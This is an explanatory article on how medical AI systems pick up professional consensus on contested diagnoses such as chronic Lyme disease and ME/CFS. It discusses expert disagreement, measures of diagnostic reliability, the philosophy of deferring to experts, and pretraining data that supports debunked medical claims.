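# Medical AI and professional consensus on contested diagnoses

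## What makes a diagnosis contested

A diagnosis is contested when qualified clinicians or researchers, not just members of the public, disagree about whether the condition exists, what causes it, where its boundary lies or what proves it. Medical AI systems learn largely from what doctors write, label and approve, and people now ask them about contested diagnoses. For example, a patient who took antibiotics for Lyme disease a year ago and still cannot get through a working day might ask a chatbot, "Do I have chronic Lyme disease, and should I ask for more antibiotics?"

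Almost any answer the chatbot gives takes a side. The Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA), the main American body of infectious-disease specialists, would roughly say "no." The International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society (ILADS), a group that advocates recognition of chronic Lyme disease, would say something closer to "possibly, and you may need longer treatment." The chatbot could truthfully say that doctors disagree, but that wouldn't help her judge which doctors have the better evidence. Deferring to the government doesn't help either. The US health department, HHS, announced in May 2026 that its Lyme web page would give patients access to ILADS's directory of clinicians, and ILADS's treatment advice contradicts the IDSA's.

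### Five kinds of dispute

Doctors who disagree about a diagnosis may be disagreeing about any of five things, and evidence that settles one can leave the others unresolved.

- Whether the condition exists. Some psychiatrists and psychologists hold that borderline personality disorder is not a real entity and that the label should go.
- What causes it. Most doctors now accept that people with ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome) are ill, and still argue about why.
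- Where its threshold lies. Since 2017 the main American heart societies have counted a blood pressure of 130/80 as hypertension, while the European Society of Cardiology has kept 140/90. Nobody doubts that high blood pressure exists, yet the American change raised the share of US adults with the diagnosis from about 32% to about 46%.
- Whether certain findings prove it in an individual. Doctors agree that violent shaking can injure a baby's brain, and some of them dispute whether a given pattern of bleeding proves that someone shook this baby.
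- How to treat it. Strictly this is a dispute about treatment, but it tends to drag the diagnosis in, because the diagnosis decides who gets the treatment and who pays. Susnjak, Palffy and colleagues (2025), in *The Lyme Disease Controversy*, recount complaints from patient organisations that insurers used the IDSA's protocols to refuse cover for long antibiotic courses.

The dispute over borderline personality disorder is about whether the condition exists at all. Watts (2024), an open critic of the label, writes in *The epistemic injustice of borderline personality disorder* that the World Health Organization was going to drop the diagnosis from ICD-11, its current classification of diseases, but restored it as a "trait qualifier" after last-minute lobbying. Watts argues that the category is so broad, and overlaps so much with autism, bipolar disorder and complex post-traumatic stress disorder,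 that it picks out no single thing. Watts also objects that if a clinician can read a patient's rejection of the diagnosis as a symptom of the disorder, nothing the patient says can count against it. Defenders reply that some patients like the label and that access to intensive therapy often depends on it. These may be good reasons to keep the label, but they are not evidence that it names a disease.

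### Hard cases, ordinary disagreement and refuted claims

A diagnosis of an accepted disease can be uncertain without being contested. Suppose a patient in Connecticut develops a facial palsy in July, and her first blood test for Lyme disease comes back negative. Her doctor does not know whether she has the disease, but doctors agree on how to find out. If she has it, a repeat test several weeks later will typically be strongly positive.

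Doctors also disagree with one another about perfectly respectable diagnoses, and they do so more than patients tend to suppose. The usual measure of how much is Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If two psychiatrists see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30 of them, they would agree on 58 patients by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58). If they actually agree on 70, kappa is only (0.70 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.29, and each psychiatrist confirms only 15 of the other's 30 depression diagnoses.

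Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, the 2013 edition of its manual of mental disorders, it ran field trials in which two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient, at most two weeks apart. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reported their agreement as kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.28 for major depressive disorder and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder, but 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. Some of the disagreement arose because patients described themselves differently on different days, so the figures slightly understate the clinicians' reliability.

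The kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.54. So clinicians agreed fairly well about who has a condition that some of their colleagues say doesn't exist, but poorly about who has major depression, whose existence hardly any of them deny. Reliability is therefore separate from whether a diagnosis is contested. Two doctors can apply the same checklist in the same way and both be wrong about whether it identifies a disease, while a low kappa may show only that a real disease has unclear boundaries.

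A contested diagnosis also differs from a claim that research has refuted. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, based on twelve children. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues published a study of 657,461 Danish children, in which vaccinated children were no more likely to develop autism than unvaccinated children. The difference is that the claim led to a clear prediction, which failed when researchers tested it on very large populations. Counting the doctors on each side would not show this difference, because a few still defend the link. Official endorsement would not show it either. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page to cast doubt on the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, although the Danish results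 had not changed.

This line is not always sharp. A single contested diagnosis, such as chronic Lyme disease, can combine several claims, some of which have held up much worse than others under testing.

### Chronic Lyme disease

Lyme disease itself is not in dispute. Ticks transmit the bacterium *Borrelia burgdorferi*, many patients develop a spreading rash, and the standard treatment at that early stage is ten days of doxycycline or two weeks of amoxicillin. *IDSA-AAN-ACR Lyme Disease Guidelines* (Lantos et al., 2020), the current American guideline from the IDSA and the national societies of neurologists and rheumatologists, accepts that some patients stay unwell. In some follow-up studies, 10 to 20% or more still report fatigue, pain or trouble thinking a year after treatment, and these symptoms can be quite disabling. ILADS, the other side in the dispute, agrees that some patients stay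 unwell.

They disagree about what to call the illness and what causes it. Mainstream researchers use the term post-treatment Lyme disease syndrome, and their case definitions require a documented infection, completed treatment and symptoms that last more than six months. "Chronic Lyme disease" has no accepted definition. Grace Marx, a CDC epidemiologist quoted in Berg's *Lyme disease misinformation has physicians searching for guidance*, describes it as a catch-all that often includes people who were never clearly diagnosed with Lyme disease. The patient who asked the chatbot had been infected and treated. Another patient with the same fatigue but no record of infection might use the same words, but the evidence about her would be different.

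The IDSA attributes the lingering symptoms to immune responses or tissue damage that outlast the bacteria. ILADS contends that living bacteria may remain, so it recommends longer antibiotic treatment. A 2026 commentary in UnHerd describes ILADS's guidance as centred on a holistic assessment of each patient, with the clinician's judgement generally preferable to a uniform protocol. *Independent Appraisal and Review of ILADS 2004 guidelines on Lyme disease* (2010) advised Britain's Health Protection Agency to leave those guidelines off its reference list and to consider warning people against them. ILADS has since adopted GRADE, a standard method for rating the strength of medical evidence. The IDSA's panel also uses GRADE, but the two groups still reach different conclusions.

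The IDSA accepts more than one course of antibiotics for Lyme disease if the patient has an objective sign of disease, such as arthritis, meningitis or nerve damage. For a knee that stays badly swollen after oral antibiotics, Lantos and colleagues suggest two to four weeks of intravenous ceftriaxone. They make a strong recommendation against further antibiotics for patients who have only fatigue, pain or poor concentration.

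That recommendation rests mainly on four randomised trials:

- The largest trial of retreatment against placebo alone took 129 previously treated patients and gave them either placebo or thirty days of intravenous ceftriaxone followed by sixty days of doxycycline. The groups did not differ in symptoms or cognition at any point up to 180 days.
- In a trial of 54 patients, 28 days of ceftriaxone improved fatigue scores at six months. Pain and cognition did not improve.
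- A third trial gave ten weeks of ceftriaxone to 23 patients and placebo to 14. Cognition at 24 weeks, the main outcome, did not differ. On secondary measures pain and physical functioning improved, and fatigue did not.
- The most recent of them gave all of its 281 patients two weeks of ceftriaxone, and then twelve weeks of one of two antibiotic regimens or placebo. Quality of life at one year was about the same in all three groups.

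The two partial gains that supporters of longer treatment can cite are weak evidence. One trial found a benefit for fatigue and none for pain, the other found the reverse, and small trials with many outcome measures tend to produce such scattered results by chance. Placebo patients improved too. The harms were more consistent. In two trials with fewer than a hundred patients between them, six patients had complications from the intravenous line and one had their gallbladder removed. Outside the trials, doctors have documented deaths from prolonged intravenous treatment.

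Still, a trial of 37 patients cannot rule out a modest benefit, or a large one in a minority. The fourth trial gave every group antibiotics, so it could compare longer treatment only with shorter treatment, not with none. The failure of months of antibiotics is also only indirect evidence against a surviving infection, because someone who believes in the infection can always say that these were the wrong drugs. Some animal studies have suggested that the bacteria can persist, but Lantos and colleagues reply that the studies vary too much in method and that no animal model reproduces human fatigue and pain. Overall, the trials count against the claim that long antibiotic courses help the typical patient. Whether bacteria sometimes survive treatment is a more open question, though the case that they do is weaker than its supporters think.

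Even the part that is agreed on is somewhat uncertain. In prospective studies that followed healthy people alongside treated Lyme patients, both groups reported symptoms such as aches and tiredness equally often. Lantos and colleagues infer that at least some patients may be attributing ordinary symptoms to a recent and memorable diagnosis. If so, the symptoms are real, but Lyme disease did not cause all of them.

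The remaining dispute is over how to show that a particular patient is infected. Standard Lyme tests measure antibodies, not bacteria, and they often miss the first weeks of infection, before the antibodies build up. A negative test therefore proves little in early infection, but advocates of chronic Lyme disease extend this argument to illnesses of several years, where it is weak. Jake Scott, an infectious-disease physician at Stanford, explains in *The wrong cure*, a 2026 opinion piece for CIDRAP, that a long infection would leave abundant IgG, the antibody type that persists for years. His patients often arrive with a positive result only for IgM, the early type, which CDC guidance tells doctors to disregard after thirty days of illness. Others have one or two positive protein bands where the criteria require five of ten, and in one study nearly half of healthy people showed the most common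 band. Lantos and colleagues put the sensitivity of antibody testing in Lyme arthritis, a late form of the disease, at 95 to 100%. A critic could fairly object that this figure comes from people with swollen knees and that nobody has shown it holds for people with fatigue alone, but the critic would then have no test to show that a patient with only fatigue is infected.

Mistakes in these diagnoses have serious consequences. In one systematic study, more than half of the patients with a chronic Lyme diagnosis had another specific disorder, such as rheumatoid arthritis, depression or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. But doctors in focus groups that Berg describes said they had no clear evidence-based guidance for patients whose symptoms persist, and had each worked out their own approach. A patient whom one doctor turns away without an explanation may well look for another doctor who offers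 one.

The official position in the United States has meanwhile become less clear. The Sick Times' *HHS hosts event and announces new initiatives for Lyme disease* (2025) reported that the department planned its own guidelines for 2026, drawing on a resource from a chronic-illness centre at Mount Sinai in New York. The partnership with ILADS followed in May. Scott, writing for CIDRAP, attacks the partnership for steering patients towards a diagnosis that is usually wrong. The HHS announcement refers to "associated chronic conditions", a term either side could accept, and does not assert that the infection persists.

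### How the published papers divide

Readers looking for medicine's view of a contested diagnosis would find different answers in different journals. Susnjak and colleagues collected 84,140 database records on Lyme disease from 2000 to 2024 and narrowed them to 1,033 abstracts relevant to the controversy. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to classify each abstract by its stance. It labeled 42% as neutral, 34% as supporting the post-treatment syndrome and 24% as supporting chronic Lyme disease.

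The same team's medRxiv version, *AI-Driven Discourse Analysis of the Lyme Disease Controversy*, breaks the count down by journal. *Clinical Infectious Diseases*, *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* and *The American Journal of Medicine* lean clearly towards the post-treatment syndrome. *Medical Hypotheses* and *Antibiotics* lean towards chronic Lyme disease, and *Ticks and Tick-borne Diseases* is nearer the middle. In the early to mid-2000s, papers favouring chronic Lyme disease outnumbered those favouring the post-treatment syndrome, but since 2010 the reverse has been true.

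| Stance of the abstract | Share of papers | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 42% | 26% |
| Supports post-treatment syndrome | 34% | 52% |
| Supports chronic Lyme disease | 24% | 22% |

The researchers are a little hasty in reading the citation figures as a hierarchy with chronic Lyme disease at the bottom. Papers that support chronic Lyme disease get nearly their proportional share of citations, and other researchers neglect the neutral papers instead.

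One reason for caution is that the study is a preprint, and two of its six authors work for a Finnish diagnostics company. As a check, two experts from the author team labelled 150 abstracts by hand, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.501. The model agreed with them about as well (0.583 and 0.508). The percentages are therefore approximate, since even specialists often disagree about which side an abstract takes. A count of papers also measures what researchers publish. Thirty of the abstracts deal with how the bacteria might survive treatment, and 90% of those support chronic Lyme disease, which is unsurprising because people who doubt that the bacteria survive rarely write papers about survival mechanisms.

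### The AI systems in question

HHS's May announcement also offered up to $2 million in prizes for tools that use AI to help patients with Lyme disease and other "invisible illnesses" get answers sooner. Anyone who builds such a tool will probably start from a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. A chatbot writes its answer by choosing a likely word or fragment, adding it to the text and running the calculation again.

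The model gets its probabilities from pretraining, in which developers have it predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, including web pages, books and journal articles. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the real continuation a little more probable. Nobody marks the sentences as true or false. The model learns to predict an IDSA guideline and a post on a Lyme forum in the same way, although developers filter their sources and give some more weight than others.

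A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of selected examples, such as medical questions with answers from doctors. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whoever sets the score decides what counts as a good answer about chronic Lyme disease. The score may come from people who pick the better of two answers, from a second model that imitates such people, or from a rubric, which is a list of criteria that physicians usually write.

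Retrieval happens when a question is asked and does not change the model's parameters. Software searches a collection of documents and gives the model passages that seem relevant, along with the patient's words. This lets a model whose training text ended in 2025 quote an announcement from May 2026. What it quotes depends on which documents are in the collection and which passages the search ranks first.

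Some medical AI systems output probabilities instead of text. An image classifier takes in a scan and gives a probability for each finding on a fixed list, and a risk classifier does the same with data such as age, blood results and past diagnoses. Developers train both on thousands of labelled examples, adjusting the parameters until the output comes close to the labels. Each label is typically a doctor's reading or a diagnosis code from the patient's record. Developers then measure the classifier's accuracy against a reference standard, the judgement or test that they treat as the right answer. A reference standard is fairly easy to supply for a broken wrist, but an ILADS clinician and an IDSA specialist might well enter opposite labels for the patient with the year of exhaustion.

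## When professional consensus deserves deference

The Lyme patient with the year of exhaustion will probably not read the four retreatment trials and check their statistics, so she has to take somebody's word. The obvious choice is the majority of specialists, and deferring to them is a good policy for most medical questions. But whether she should defer to them on a contested diagnosis depends on how they came to agree.

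### How medicine arrives at a consensus

The guideline panel is the most influential route to professional consensus. A specialist society or government body appoints a group of clinicians, research methodologists and sometimes patients, who choose the questions, commission a review of the studies and vote on recommendations or negotiate them. The guideline often does not show which recommendations passed unanimously and which only just passed. The choice of members can matter more than the vote. For example, a panel of IDSA members and a panel of ILADS members would each agree fairly quickly about long antibiotic courses but reach opposite conclusions.

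Panels usually grade their evidence. Under GRADE, the method that both Lyme societies use, a panel rates its certainty about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and the panel lowers the rating for faults such as likely bias, inconsistent results, small samples or patients who differ from those the guideline covers. It then decides separately whether its recommendation is strong or conditional. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but each step takes judgement. A strong recommendation can rest on low-certainty evidence, for example when the panel thinks a treatment's dangers plainly outweigh a doubtful benefit. A reader who sees only "strong" may assume it describes the evidence.

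Where trials are scarce, researchers often use a Delphi process. They send a questionnaire to a group of experts, collect anonymous answers, show everyone how the group answered, and ask again. After two or three rounds they declare a consensus on any statement that passes a threshold, often 70 or 80% agreement. Anonymity stops a senior professor from dominating the discussion. But dissenters can see from the feedback that they are outnumbered, and some of them will change their answers or drop out for that reason alone. Readers can't tell from a final figure of 85% how many experts were persuaded by a good argument and how many were swayed by the first-round totals.

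When specialists are surveyed, those with strong views are more likely to reply, and the survey rarely establishes whether respondents have read the research. *Expert Disagreement* (2017), an essay by a risk-communication consultant, argues that most expert opinion is second-hand, because experts who haven't read the key studies repeat what other experts say the studies found.

### Why agreement is evidence at all

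The argument for deferring has two premises. Specialists are more likely than chance to be right about a question in their field, and their mistakes are at least partly independent. If both are true, many specialists will seldom make the same mistake, so their agreement is evidence that they are right. Someone who cannot judge the evidence should then believe what most of them believe.

The Marquis de Condorcet gave this argument a mathematical form in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of

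C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is above one half, this probability rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

| Number of experts | Majority right if each expert is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each expert is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If each expert is right only 60% of the time, the majority of 101 experts is still almost always right. But as the last column shows, if each expert is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be wrong.

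Competent doctors can agree on a wrong answer when the evidence they share is misleading. For much of the twentieth century, a gastroenterologist who knew the literature well would have blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress and missed the bacterium that causes most of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in tension for roughly this reason. Experts who rely on the same evidence do not err independently. We could restore their independence by holding that evidence fixed and asking only how each expert reasons from it, but if the evidence is misleading, each expert is then probably wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the "infallibility" of huge groups is an artefact of the theorem's assumptions.

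### What shared error does to the numbers

A standard formula gives a sense of how much independence matters. Suppose n experts each estimate some quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The average of their estimates has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts to which the group is equivalent:

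m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of 100 experts correlate at 0.3, the group is equivalent to m = 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent experts. Adding another 900 experts barely changes m, because it can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, the 100 experts would be equivalent to about nine independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached the same general result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

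The formula is for averages of numerical estimates, so it applies only roughly to yes-or-no votes. Still, a majority of three independent experts who are each right 60% of the time is right about 65% of the time, far below 98%. The correlation of 0.3 is also only an illustration. To measure how correlated experts' errors are on a contested diagnosis, researchers would have to know which answers were wrong, which is what the experts disagree about.

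The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, works out when one more expert's agreement should move a listener at all. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose that expert X believes it and then expert Y does too. By the rules of probability, the strength of their joint testimony is

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

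The second bracket measures how much evidence Y's agreement adds. If Y is as likely to follow X when H is false as when H is true, that bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H.

Suppose a patient thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert, X, is four times as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. After learning that X believes it, the patient should be 80% confident. If X's colleague Y agrees, but would repeat X's view nine times out of ten whether or not the claim were true, the patient should stay at 80%. If Y is as reliable as X and reached the same view independently, the patient's confidence should rise to 94%. Even without running a separate experiment, Y adds some evidence by examining X's reasons, provided Y would have been more likely to object if the claim were false.

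Doctors' errors can become correlated, partly because doctors learn from the same textbooks and teachers. In *Medicine Doesn't Have a Ground Truth*, John Lee, an emergency physician who writes as hitdoc, recalls how he came to prescribe opioids freely after training in the 1990s. He heard from the pain societies, the guidelines, the hospital accreditor and his supervising doctors that pain was undertreated and that opioids were less dangerous than the alternatives. If these sources were largely repeating one another, their agreement was closer to one confirmation than four.

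Funding can skew a whole literature. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may arise because companies fund studies of drugs they expect to work, but a doctor who reads only the conclusions would be misled either way.

In narrow fields, everyone also depends on the same few trials. If a thousand infectious-disease specialists reject long antibiotic courses because of the same four trials, their agreement adds little to the evidence from those trials, which may well be enough on its own.

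Doctors also face pressure not to dissent. Lee writes that a doctor who refused to go along with the opioid consensus would have looked like an outlier, not a hero. Clinicians outside the mainstream face similar pressure. An ILADS clinician who stopped believing in persistent infection would risk losing patients, income and friends.

### How an outsider can choose

When experts disagree, patients have to choose between them without being experts themselves. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that patients could use: the arguments each side gives, the number of other experts who agree, the experts' credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record.

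An outsider comparing two experts can start with their arguments, but will find many of them hard to judge. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if outsiders cannot check it, and most steps in a specialist's argument are esoteric. The outsider may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves the strongest ones unanswered. Goldman thinks it is reasonable to treat this as a sign that the first expert has greater expertise, but he warns that a quick, smooth answer may only show skill at debating.

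Track records are potentially the best evidence that a professional consensus deserves deference, because an esoteric claim can become easy to check later. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. Contested diagnoses usually lack such a check. For example, no later event settles for both sides whether a patient's fatigue came from surviving bacteria.

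Outsiders can sometimes judge clinicians' track records on a contested diagnosis. When a patient diagnosed with chronic Lyme turns out to have rheumatoid arthritis or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, everyone can see that the first diagnosis was wrong or at least incomplete. The finding that more than half of patients with a chronic Lyme diagnosis had another specific disorder therefore counts against the clinicians who made those diagnoses, but it is weak evidence about the patients for whom nobody found another explanation.

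The outsider can also ask the experts what the evidence is before asking what follows from it. Goldman distinguishes the primary questions in a field, such as whether the infection persists, from secondary questions about what studies exist and how researchers have assessed them. An IDSA specialist and an ILADS clinician could agree that a trial of 129 patients found no difference between antibiotics and placebo, and still disagree about why. If one of them misreports the trial, the outsider can discover this without medical training.

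### Authorities or advisers

Once the patient has found an expert she has good reason to trust, she has to decide what to do with her own opinion.

Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher who defends belief on authority, argues that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces my other reasons instead of adding to them. She states this as a pre-emption thesis in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014). Deferring in this way is justified if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out for myself. Baril, in a review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*, infers that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite.

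The main argument for deference comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions in some area, the patient is right about 60%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42% of the questions, and the doctor will be right in six of every seven disagreements. If the patient has nothing else to go on, she does best by always following the doctor.

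Zagzebski also points to experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about three-quarters of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that none of this requires anyone to replace their own reasons. If the patient gave the doctor's word enough weight that it always overrode her own view, she would get the same 90%. She could do better by following the doctor except when she knows the doctor is wrong.

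The last suggestion, that a patient overrule her doctor only when she knows the doctor is wrong, is less helpful than it sounds. It would improve her record, since nobody can know something false, but in practice she can only overrule the doctor when she feels sure. Whether that helps depends on how often she is wrong when she feels sure.

Lackey's other objections are stronger. Zagzebski accepts that a patient may stop regarding a physician as an authority if the physician prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. But the patient can see that this advice is absurd only by comparing it with other things she knows about pills, and pre-emption was meant to rule out that weighing. Pre-emption also gives no guidance when two apparent authorities contradict each other, as they do for a patient with a contested diagnosis. If each one's word replaces all her other reasons, she has no basis for choosing between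 them.

Lackey proposes that we treat experts as advisers. What they tell us is evidence, sometimes overwhelming, that we weigh with everything else. A good adviser can also explain their advice. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague said so. The diagnosis is correct, but she hasn't seen the test results and can't answer his questions about it. Lackey thinks experts should be able to answer questions about what they assert. A chatbot that can report only that most specialists reject chronic Lyme disease has much the same shortcoming.

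Lackey argues that laypeople may be able to weigh evidence of an expert's reliability even when they know too little to assess the expert's claims. Someone who understands nothing about gunshot residue may still have plenty of evidence that a particular forensic scientist is reliable, and may reasonably defer to that scientist almost completely.

Lackey seems to be right that expert opinion is evidence and does not replace other evidence. Lackey's advice on choosing between experts looks weak, though. It says that even if we can't tell who is more reliable, we can tell who explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. But a private clinic that gives a patient an hour and a clear account of hidden infection may easily do better than a hurried hospital specialist on all three and still be wrong, because these qualities, though good in an adviser, are poor evidence about *Borrelia*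 infection.

Zagzebski's position is also less deferential to institutions than it first appears. Writing mainly about the Catholic Church, she accepts that people in power who lead a community's reflection on itself are strongly biased towards keeping their power. She thinks communities have an obligation to listen to outside criticism and internal dissent, which would be good advice for medical societies too.

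### A consensus that changed: ME/CFS

ME/CFS is a good test of these ideas because the official advice on it reversed. It has no definitive diagnostic test, and patients typically get worse after exertion. In 2007 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, nonetheless supported graded exercise therapy for mild and moderate cases. Patients start this therapy at a manageable level of activity and increase it in planned steps. The theory was that inactivity and loss of fitness help prolong the illness.

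The largest test of that theory was the PACE trial, which reported its main results in *The Lancet* in 2011. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an analysis of public comments about ME/CFS, reports that the trial randomised 641 patients to pacing (staying within one's limits), cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), graded exercise or specialist medical care. CBT and graded exercise improved fatigue and physical functioning more than the other two.

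Critics attacked the PACE trial on several grounds. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, and the main outcomes were their own ratings of fatigue and functioning, so a therapy that encouraged them to think of themselves as improving could improve their scores without changing the illness. Some public commenters also complained that PACE defined the illness too broadly for its results to mean much. The researchers changed their scoring after the trial had begun. A patient could enter with a physical-function score of 65 out of 100 and later count as being in the normal range with a worse score of 60.

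The investigators replied that they had made the changes before looking at the results and with their oversight committee's approval. In 2016 they published an analysis under the original rules. About 20% of patients improved with CBT or graded exercise, against about 10% with specialist care alone. In the 2011 paper, the figures were about 60% and 45%. The treatments still did better than specialist care alone, but far fewer patients improved than readers of the first paper would have thought. Rescoring could not fix the deeper problem that patients rated themselves and knew which treatment they had received.

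NICE's draft of a new ME/CFS guideline, published in November 2020, told doctors not to offer exercise as a treatment or cure. *Turning a Corner in ME/CFS Research*, which is openly hostile to graded exercise, recounts how NICE halted the final version just before its planned publication in August 2021, after objections from within the medical establishment, and then arranged a round table between the two sides. The guideline came out that October. According to *The Updated NICE Guidance Exposed the Serious Flaws in CBT*, it rejects any programme based on fixed increases in activity and tells patients to stay within their "energy envelope". *What Primary Care Practitioners Need to Know about the New NICE Guideline* explains that the guideline keeps CBT only as support for living with the illness.

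Many specialists rejected the change. Researchers from Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands argued in *The Lancet* that the evidence for CBT and graded exercise had grown since 2007, and called the guideline "more ideology than science". White and fifty co-authors then claimed to have found eight anomalies in NICE's review. Vink and Partyka-Vink (2025), in *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature*, identify three of the group's claims as the most important: that NICE redefined the disease, that both treatments work, and that graded exercise does not involve fixed increases. White's group also objected that NICE had preferred patient surveys to trial data when judging harm.

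Vink and Partyka-Vink, two independent researchers on the critics' side, reply that a group of doctors had redefined the disease in the 1990s. They also argue that PACE's manual for therapists shows that the increases were fixed. An outsider could partly check this last point by reading the manual. If the manual requires therapists to keep to a planned schedule even when symptoms flare, White's group is wrong about the treatment that PACE tested, however many people signed the article.

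The signatures add little weight because the 51 signatories did not each reach the argument independently, and Peter White, the lead author, was one of PACE's principal investigators. NICE's supporters point out that the American Institute of Medicine in 2015 and the Dutch Health Council in 2018 reached conclusions similar to NICE's, but that agreement should be discounted too, because those bodies reviewed largely the same trials.

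NICE had good reason to stop recommending graded exercise, because the case for a benefit rests on self-ratings by patients who knew which treatment they were getting. The claim that graded exercise does lasting harm is less certain, because much of its support comes from surveys, which people who got worse are probably more likely to fill in. NICE could be right to have withdrawn the therapy even if its critics are right about how it weighed the harms.

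Deference alone would not have led anyone to that position. A doctor who followed NICE would have offered graded exercise in September 2021 and refused it in November, although the PACE results were ten years old by then. A chatbot trained mostly on older text might still recommend it. A doctor who followed the majority of specialists would have had to decide which specialists to count, and that choice would probably have determined the answer.

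### How often medicine reverses itself

People who distrust medical consensus often cite a 2013 study by Prasad and colleagues, who reviewed original articles published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested a practice already in use. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 upheld the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, a later review, cites the same 40% as evidence that reversal is common.

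The 40% is a share of the practices that researchers chose to re-test and a leading journal chose to publish, not of everything doctors do. Researchers don't run trials to check whether a broken wrist needs setting, and they are more likely to test a practice they already doubt. The rate also varies with the journals searched. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* examined cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and found 495 randomised trials of established practices, of which it counted 64 (about 13%) as reversals. For 41 of those 64, nobody had yet pooled the available trials, so some of the reversals may not last. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* lists 396 more reversals from general medicine, but that count doesn't show how likely any particular practice is to fail.

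A reversal of consensus can also be mistaken. In 2002 a large American trial of hormone therapy for menopause stopped early because of harms, and many doctors stopped prescribing the therapy. Lee argues that the headlines did not distinguish between the risks for women who began treatment around menopause and the risks for those who began much later, and that many women then went without a treatment that would have helped them.

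Above all, readers can't tell from a count of reversals which side of a dispute is due for reversal. Long antibiotic courses for chronic Lyme disease were already in use when researchers tested them and found little or no benefit, so on Prasad's method they would look more like one of the 146 reversed practices. Supporters of the diagnosis nonetheless sometimes present themselves as the next dissenters whom medicine will vindicate. NICE changed its ME/CFS guideline after re-reading old trials, not because of a decisive new one, so the change would not appear in such a count. If Prasad's team had also searched *The Lancet* and continued for one more year, to 2011, they might well have listed PACE among the studies that upheld an established practice.

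## How consensus gets into a medical AI system

A medical AI system can pick up a majority view at every stage of development, but that view isn't always the one most specialists hold. Pretraining favours whatever the text repeats most often. Labels and scoring criteria usually come from a fairly small group of doctors whom the developer chooses, and retrieval depends on which documents are in the collection. On a contested diagnosis, these sources may well conflict.

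### Pretraining text

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) estimated how much support twelve disputed or debunked medical claims had in Dolma, C4 and RedPajama, three public text collections that developers use for pretraining. For each claim, they took up to 100 documents in which its two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appeared within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then classified each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither. The support ratio is the number of supporting documents divided by the number that took either side.

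| Claim | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoride in water raises cancer risk | 61% | 75% | 56% |
| Gerson therapy (a strict diet) treats cancer | 52% | 50% | 57% |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 54% | 47% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 44% | 25% |
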